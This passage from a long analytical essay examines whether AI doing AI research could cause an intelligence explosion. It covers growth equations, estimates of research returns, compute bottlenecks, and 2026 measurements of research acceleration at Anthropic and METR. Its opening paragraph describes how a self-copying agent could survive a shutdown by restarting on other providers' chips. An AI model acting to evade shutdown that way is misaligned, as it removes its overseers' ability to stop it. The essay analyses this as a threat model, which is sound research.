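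A shutdown might also be temporary, because an agent that kept its files elsewhere could start again on another provider's chips. If the five largest owners' share of computing power were unchanged in 2026, the 29% outside their control would amount to about 14 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1.8 million copies. Most of it is in use, but a few thousand copies would need only a tiny part of it. Keeping them out would require smaller providers, including those in other countries, to recognise and refuse the same customer.

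## AI that improves AI: what the growth equations allow

A self-copying agent that sells its work needs more chips for every additional copy. AI systems that do research on AI can also grow by improving their software, which lets the same chips do more work. Recursive self-improvement is the process of AI systems doing some or all of the work of building better AI systems. Good expected it to cause an explosion. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, an explosion requires each improvement to speed up research by more than the added difficulty of finding the next one slows it down. Economists have an equation for comparing these two effects.

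### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for their productivity. The equation is Kremer's general equation for ideas, written with different letters.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 52%, because some of them pursue the same ideas or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

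If the number of researchers is fixed, any β above zero makes percentage growth fall towards zero. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had also grown exponentially.

AI could supply researchers in a different way. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power used for research. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is

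L = CA

Doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce without any new chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this has the form dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential when p is 1 and singular when p is greater than 1. The singular case occurs when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when the ratio r = λ/β is greater than 1.

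The ratio called research returns, or r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives the example of a field where doubling the research input quadruples efficiency, so r is 2. When r is above 1, each round of research enlarges the AI workforce by more than the next round requires, and progress accelerates.

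Ord uses r for the exponent p, while Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for research returns. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.1 in Ord's notation and 1.2 in Tadepalli's. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write φ for 1 − β and state the same condition as φ + λ > 1.

The two quantities are related by

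p = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r)

Since λ is at most 1, p cannot exceed 2 however high the returns are. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Research returns, r | Growth exponent, p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 11% longer | 16.7 years | never |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 10 years | never |
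| 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 14.9 years |
| 2 | 1.3 | 19% shorter | 4.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 3 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

With returns of 0.8, growth does not explode, but ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, still take less than 17 years. With returns of 1.2, growth in theory becomes infinite in a finite time, but the first ten doublings take only two and a half years less than under ordinary exponential growth. For anyone concerned about the next few doublings, the length of the first one may matter more than whether returns are slightly above or below 1.

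The equation describes growth in the amount of AI labour rather than in the intelligence of the AI systems. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli worries, conversely, that the equation makes an explosion look too easy. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

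### Estimates of research returns

Measuring λ and β separately is difficult, but one can estimate their ratio, r, from two growth rates. If research effort and software efficiency have both grown at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubled every year while effort doubled every 18 months, r would be 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method in a 2025 paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* For several areas of AI, they compared how quickly training efficiency had doubled with how quickly research inputs had grown. Their estimates of r ranged from 1 to 4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a central value of 1.2, based on computer vision. Tadepalli compares these figures with a new estimate and with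 those made by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for two areas of AI.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of AI | none listed | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
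| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Tadepalli's figure differs from most of the others because it relies mainly on the computing power needed to run a model rather than train it. Once AI systems do the research, this determines how many can work at once. The main evidence is the rate of decline in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates based on training, it suggests that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the two rates is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

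Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The data also have problems that better statistics would not fix. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that detailed records of software research over time are rare. It also warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if software progress elsewhere produced some of the gains. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes errors in both directions. Some analyses used figures for software progress that were too low, and correcting them makes an explosion more likely. But much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs, and those would help less if the supply of chips stayed fixed.

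### Work that AI systems cannot yet do

The equation L = CA assumes that AI systems can do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. Let α be the share that AI systems can do. However efficient they become, research can then speed up by a factor of at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily extra work on some tasks makes up for too little work on others. At σ = 0, extra work cannot make up for the shortfall at all. With nine-tenths of the tasks automated, the limit at σ = 0 is ten times, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. At Tadepalli's main value, 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

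The limit also rises as AI systems take over more of the tasks. An explosion is possible even if people always have something left to do, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli therefore requires returns to efficiency and returns to capability to both exceed 1 for an explosion. Returns to capability measure how fast the limit rises as research effort grows. Both conditions are needed because the remaining human work holds back progress if only efficiency improves, and a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves.

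Tadepalli estimated capability returns from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI systems can complete. This length doubled about every 131 days between 2023 and 2025. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests, so that each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above 1. But METR's 96 tasks may not represent AI research well, especially projects that take people months. The estimated range, 0.60 to 8.22, also includes values too low for an explosion.

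Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of the runs. The ranges reflect disagreements between published studies rather than measured probabilities, so this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which could stop the loop by itself. The outcome depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. No run produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, while 85% did when it was in the fastest fifth.

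### Feedback that comes in steps

Ord shows that singular growth is harder to achieve than Jones's equation suggests, because the equation treats improvement as continuous. In practice, a company trains a model, uses it to help develop the next one, and doesn't get the benefit until that next model is ready.

If A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement instead comes in steps, with A² added at the end of each unit, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is still finite after any number of these steps, and if each step takes the same time, only finitely many fit into any finite period.

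To reach infinity by a finite date, the system must complete infinitely many steps before then. Let Tₙ be the generation time of step n, and let ΔAₙ be the improvement that the step produces. Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite

The generation times must add up to a finite total, while the improvements must add up to more than any limit. Generation times of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 1. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but they fail the condition because their sum grows without limit.

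The second condition is weak enough that even shrinking improvements of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy it. But if the generation times do not shrink fast enough, no improvement per step, however large, can make up for it. A falling doubling time is therefore not a sign of singular growth, since bigger gains per step could be the only cause.

Some continuous equations also give growth that is super-exponential but not singular. If dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to reach infinity from a starting level A₀ is

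∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If A grows at the rate f(A), it reaches infinity in a finite time when f(A) = A², but not when f(A) = A log A. In the second case, A still eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord suggests that an equation like the second might apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose. Growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time is a narrow exception in continuous models, but it is the normal kind of super-exponential growth when feedback comes in steps.

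### Solomonoff's example

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion driven by shrinking generation times. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years and that AI systems take over the research needed to keep it doubling. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

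2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4

Computing speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because someone has to build and test the new chips. The first five doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. At year 4, when speed would have become infinite without this limit, the computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. By the end of year 6 they are 8,192 times as fast as at the start, compared with 8 times if the doublings had kept taking two years. The three-month minimum prevents the singularity, but few institutions could keep up with the growth that remains.

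Ord thinks such a minimum is particularly likely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI system can improve the software that connects a model to its tools within seconds, but this software is only a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the possible improvements would probably soon run out. Ord suggests that leading AI companies might have to report their generation times.

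More intelligent systems could shorten a loop by wasting fewer experiments, but only up to a point. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picks the best hypothesis progresses at most ten times as fast as one that deliberately picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. This limit is the ratio of how often the two agents deliberately pick the best hypothesis, and it does not rise when the problem gets harder.

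### How the growth might end

Ord combines these limits to describe a possible explosion in phases. It starts with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI systems take over more of the work, generation times shrink and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth becomes super-exponential. When generation times cannot fall further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability levels off towards a ceiling, and the late part of the curve looks logistic. Exponential growth here requires each step to multiply ability by a roughly constant factor. If each step added only a constant amount, the curve would approach a straight line instead.

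Several of Ord's possible ceilings have to do with chips, neural networks and training data. Two more fundamental ones are the limits of reasoning itself and the resources within reach. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game stacked against it, and could not predict some chaotic systems. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow. An explosion could stall well below either of these ceilings, so it would not necessarily produce a nearly all-knowing system, and different explosions could end at different levels.

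The apparent shape of the growth also depends on the measure. An AI system that makes mistakes at random, on average once every ten hours, completes a one-hour task without a mistake about 90% of the time. With one mistake every 100 hours the figure is 99%, and with one every 1,000 hours it is 99.9%. Even if the time between mistakes went to infinity on a particular date, the success rate would only reach 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in the original equations turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

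Switching to a logarithmic scale, such as Elo ratings, causes less trouble, because if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Measures that leave something out cause more serious problems. For example, unlimited efficiency would not guarantee that a system could do every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and without a reliable way to score answers, performance might level off however much computing power was available.

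### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad looked for the strong evidence that an explosion would require in two well-known arguments for one, and found it in neither.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was the difference between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also doesn't separate intelligence from design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but worse at designing computers.

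The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the rate at which intelligence rises as the design effort applied, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence I, and difficulty is proportional to 1/I, then

dI/dt = kI²

In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. This corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in Jones's equation, which means that researchers never duplicate each other's work and ideas never get harder to find. The exponent p is then 2, the highest the equation allows. Bostrom defended the assumption on the premise that computers had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, given the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research.

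Both criticisms are sound, but the eighteenfold fall in research productivity doesn't show that returns are too low for an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about 4.2 doublings. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives research returns of about 5, far above the threshold. The comparison is rough, because the industry also spent far more on factories and equipment, and more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence. But it does show that research productivity can fall during an explosive feedback loop.

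The best general reply to the argument that ideas get harder to find is that estimates of r already include diminishing returns, through β, and indicate whether the growing AI workforce would outweigh them. Thorstad himself notes that many models of an explosion account for falling research productivity. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the feedback loop could overcome this decline, but describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

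The reply does not answer Thorstad's demand for evidence that fast growth will last. Estimates of r come from a limited period, and returns could fall as researchers use up the remaining improvements. Ord agrees that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion. The data therefore make an explosion plausible but do not justify confidence in growth of many orders of magnitude.

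Some people who take an explosion seriously make more modest predictions than Bostrom did. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance that better software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Thorstad argues that slower or smaller growth makes a catastrophe harder to defend as a prediction, because rival projects would have time to catch up and people would have time to learn and react. That is true of growth over decades, but three years of progress in one would leave much less time, even though the growth would be far from infinite.

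### Problems that resist intelligence

Another argument for limits comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. No program can solve certain problems, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Others are solvable in principle but quickly become impractical as they get larger.

The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Cleverer methods avoid checking every route, but if the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP is true, no method can solve every case exactly in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of cities. If each extra city doubled the work, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in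 the same time. A more intelligent system would face the same limit, because it applies to every possible method.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

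Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that Naam's claim that progress would go into reverse makes no sense, since the AI could copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor. Jones's equation gives a more sensible version of Naam's case. If research accumulates and the total effort needed to reach level A is proportional to A², then β is 2. With no duplicated effort, λ is 1, research returns are 0.5 and p is 0, so ability rises by the same amount every year. Naam would be right that there was no explosion, but wrong about the reversal. His assumption also implies lower returns than any of the central estimates for AI software, and complexity theory does not establish it.

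Branwen argues more broadly that concluding AI will be weak because problems are hard requires several further steps, most of which fail. Theorems about hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Real problems are often easier, and a nearly perfect answer will do. Programs have found the exact shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length.

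Another option is often to replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly, but intelligence agencies have read encrypted messages without solving those problems, by stealing keys, tampering with computers in the post and exploiting mistakes in software.

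A small advantage can have large effects. Branwen compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Komodo's expected score in a single game would be 94%. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match 99.8% of the time. Chess is a hard problem in the theoretical sense, and neither player comes close to solving it. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that machines could defeat humanity without solving such problems efficiently, as long as their imperfect methods were better than people's.

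These are good reasons not to expect AI to stop improving at the human level, but they provide much less evidence about how fast it would improve. One of Branwen's answers to diminishing returns is that a capable AI could use thousands or millions of times more computing power. Someone would have to build and power the chips, and where the work doubles with each small increase in the size of the problem, a millionfold increase in computing power would cover only about 20 of those small increases.

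## AI that improves AI: what has been measured

Branwen's remedy for diminishing returns is far more computing power, which Jones's equation leaves out. AI research needs chips to run experiments. Someone who thinks of a better way to train models has to train at least a small one to find out whether it works. If the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips stayed the same, most of the researchers might have to wait to use them. The strength of this limit, called the compute bottleneck, depends on how far researchers can make up for missing experiments with extra thought, for example by picking better experiments or learning the same lesson from smaller ones.

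### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily a company can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which the company changes the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, and the company responds by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If it needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs frames and wheels, σ is 0.

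Let K be the computing power for research, L the amount of research labour and γ the weight on computing power. The usual formula for their combined effect, F, is

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). In the table, both inputs have equal weight, and labour increases while the chips stay fixed. Each entry shows how many times larger the research effort becomes.

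| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | none |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, but it may be high. At σ = 0.8, AI researchers could speed up the work many times over before a shortage of chips prevented further speedup.

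In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out what this means for an explosion in software alone. If σ is above 1, research returns must exceed 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, returns must exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights. If σ is below 1, no amount of AI labour is enough unless ideas get easier to find as research goes on, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

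They then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four AI companies: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. This gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They collected staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power each company used for training, and assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and chips.

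The first calculation uses computing power as the input. As its price fell sharply relative to wages, companies increased their computing power per employee by proportionally more, which gives a σ of 2.58. This estimate suggests that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

The second calculation counts experiments near the size of a company's largest models. Computing got cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a shrinking share of their money on staff, which suggests they could not do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

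Both results rest on a weak assumption about how much computing power went to research. The only available figure was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of large experiments constant, even though the second calculation is supposed to explain changes in that number. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also doubtful, because accounting for the size of the training runs changed σ enormously, and it should have made no difference if the estimate were correct.

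Later work has not replaced these estimates with a firm one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of AI research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

This assumes that σ is 1 and raises the research returns needed for an explosion from 1 to about 1.8. Only one central estimate for AI software is higher, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models.

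### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it adopted in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. By September the share had passed 90%, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of an Anthropic filing with the US securities regulator.

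Code per engineer also rose, to eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 and, according to the same summary, to more than 45 times that level in the third. Anthropic cautions that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

Kwa tried to work out how much the eightfold increase was worth. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work have a σ of 1, total output per researcher rises by a factor of

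8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The answer hardly depends on σ, as it is 2.75 when σ is 0.5 and 2.91 when σ is 2. If σ were low, researchers would have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much, whereas with a high σ they would have spent more time coding and needed less of a speed-up.

AI-written code may also be wordier. An earlier METR trial gives a rough figure of 1.83 times as many lines for the same job. If that is right, output per researcher rises by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa estimates about 2.5. Under Greenblatt's rule, even the full 2.8 would speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.8, because the number of chips did not rise as much.

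The 45-fold figure is harder to use. The same arithmetic gives 6.7 times the output per researcher, but the result now depends heavily on σ. Engineers may also be generating a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa mentions colleagues who built a web page to watch their AI agents, or redid all of a project's statistics for a single check.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be unreliable. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median answer was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. The company suspects the true figure was lower. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported in February that its attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools had produced unreliable results, largely because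 more developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI.

Another measure is the share of research that AI systems lead. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. Anthropic uses "led" to mean that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. People and Claude worked together on about 90% of the research, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. The figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and Anthropic has urged its competitors to publish the same measurements.

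As AI systems write more, people have more to check, and Anthropic found that human review of code had become a new bottleneck. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that its employees worked. Even employees outside technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some now spend their time building tools to monitor the agents instead. If the tools work, review will delay work less, but employees will know less about what the agents have done.

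### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the output of research, rather than an input such as the amount of code written, by asking whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

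The public evidence for this comes mainly from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many tests into one number. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. The tests have clear right answers, and METR is unsure how far the result applies to other work.

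METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it found that AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, in METR's words, "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions include METR's estimates of progress in algorithms and its details of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That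 finding has the most bearing on whether limits will hold AI back, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic and had reasons to be cautious about a high number. Its team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's private estimate was also close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research, though the pace had not yet doubled. In a confidential version of that document, the company put its central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2.

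The difference matters because Anthropic uses such figures to judge risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's result also bears on the compute bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest views, on which more labour is almost useless without more chips. Of the values in the table above, a σ of 0 is ruled out and 0.5 is hard to believe, because at 0.5 research would already be near its maximum speed. A σ of 0.8 would still fit. The result does little to exclude a bottleneck that takes effect later, which Davidson has always considered the most plausible kind.

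No one has observed AI improving AI on a fixed supply of chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies total research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI researchers. Some algorithms may work only in very large models. If so, a halt in the growth of training compute would also slow the discovery of better software.

### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

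METR's other main measure, the time horizon, covers the whole industry. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and found that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's June report gives a horizon of about four minutes for a Claude model in March 2024, an hour and a half for one a year later and 12 hours for one a year after that. METR put a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The November update added tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*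 (2026).

Anthropic also reported that the doubling time for time horizons had fallen from seven months to about four. A strengthening feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so could a change in training methods, and time horizons alone are not enough to distinguish the two. Developers have, for example, relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check.

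Models do much worse on tasks that can't be graded automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, a normal part of its own research, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative ways of testing models and was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended tasks, but thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

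Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

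Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed a model the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better about 20% of the time.

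### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Naam earlier argued from complexity theory, but in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) he argues from data. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. However, he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to keep itself going, and stronger still to run away.

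A simplified loop, which is not Naam's own model, shows what such a shortfall would mean. Suppose that new chips and new staff bring one unit of progress in every round, and that each unit of progress brings g more units in the next round. If g is below 1, the pace settles at

1 / (1 − g)

units a round. If g is 1 or more, the pace keeps climbing. A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a g of between 0.1 and 0.2, and speeds up progress by 11% to 25%. If the chips and staff stopped growing, so that nothing new came in from outside, progress would soon fade.

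To support the claim, Naam argues that research is harder than the tests that AI systems do well on, and that large gains on those tests turn into much smaller gains in practice. He adds that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, and that ideas get harder to find, so developers may need better AI researchers just to keep progress from slowing. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration, but concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be the next to do so, and that better data are needed.

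METR published its assessment about six weeks later. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in speed, it has made progress 1.8 times as fast, which requires a g of 0.44 in the simplified loop. That is more than twice the top of Naam's range, but less than half of what the loop would need to sustain itself. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 would give a g of 0.19, within Naam's range, and its high figure of 3 would give 0.62. The formula assumes that the pace has settled, so all of these values are too low if it is still climbing. The assessment is therefore evidence that Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is too low, but a doubling in speed does not show that the loop can sustain itself.

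His claim that there is no acceleration depends on what is measured. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, mostly in programming and mathematics. It warns that AI may not have sped up in the same way on work whose answers are harder to check. The public record also leaves out unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

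The vertical axis of any such graph has a more basic problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, which predates Naam's essay, that nobody has a scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, the shape of a curve may reflect the test rather than the ability.

Suppose the first round of improvement doubles a system's efficiency, and each later round brings 80% as many doublings as the one before. Measured in doublings, the loop weakens from the start, but efficiency itself, starting from 1, rises by 1, 1.5, 1.9, 2.3, 2.5 and 2.6 over the first six rounds, and only then do the gains shrink. On either scale, improvement levels off at five doublings, or 32 times the original efficiency. The objection therefore weakens both Naam's argument and METR's estimate, because each depends on the choice of scale.

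Noah Smith, the economics blogger who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI abilities are rising so quickly anyway. A loop that fades after a 32-fold improvement would fall short of a singularity, but it could still cause great harm.

### Friction at each step

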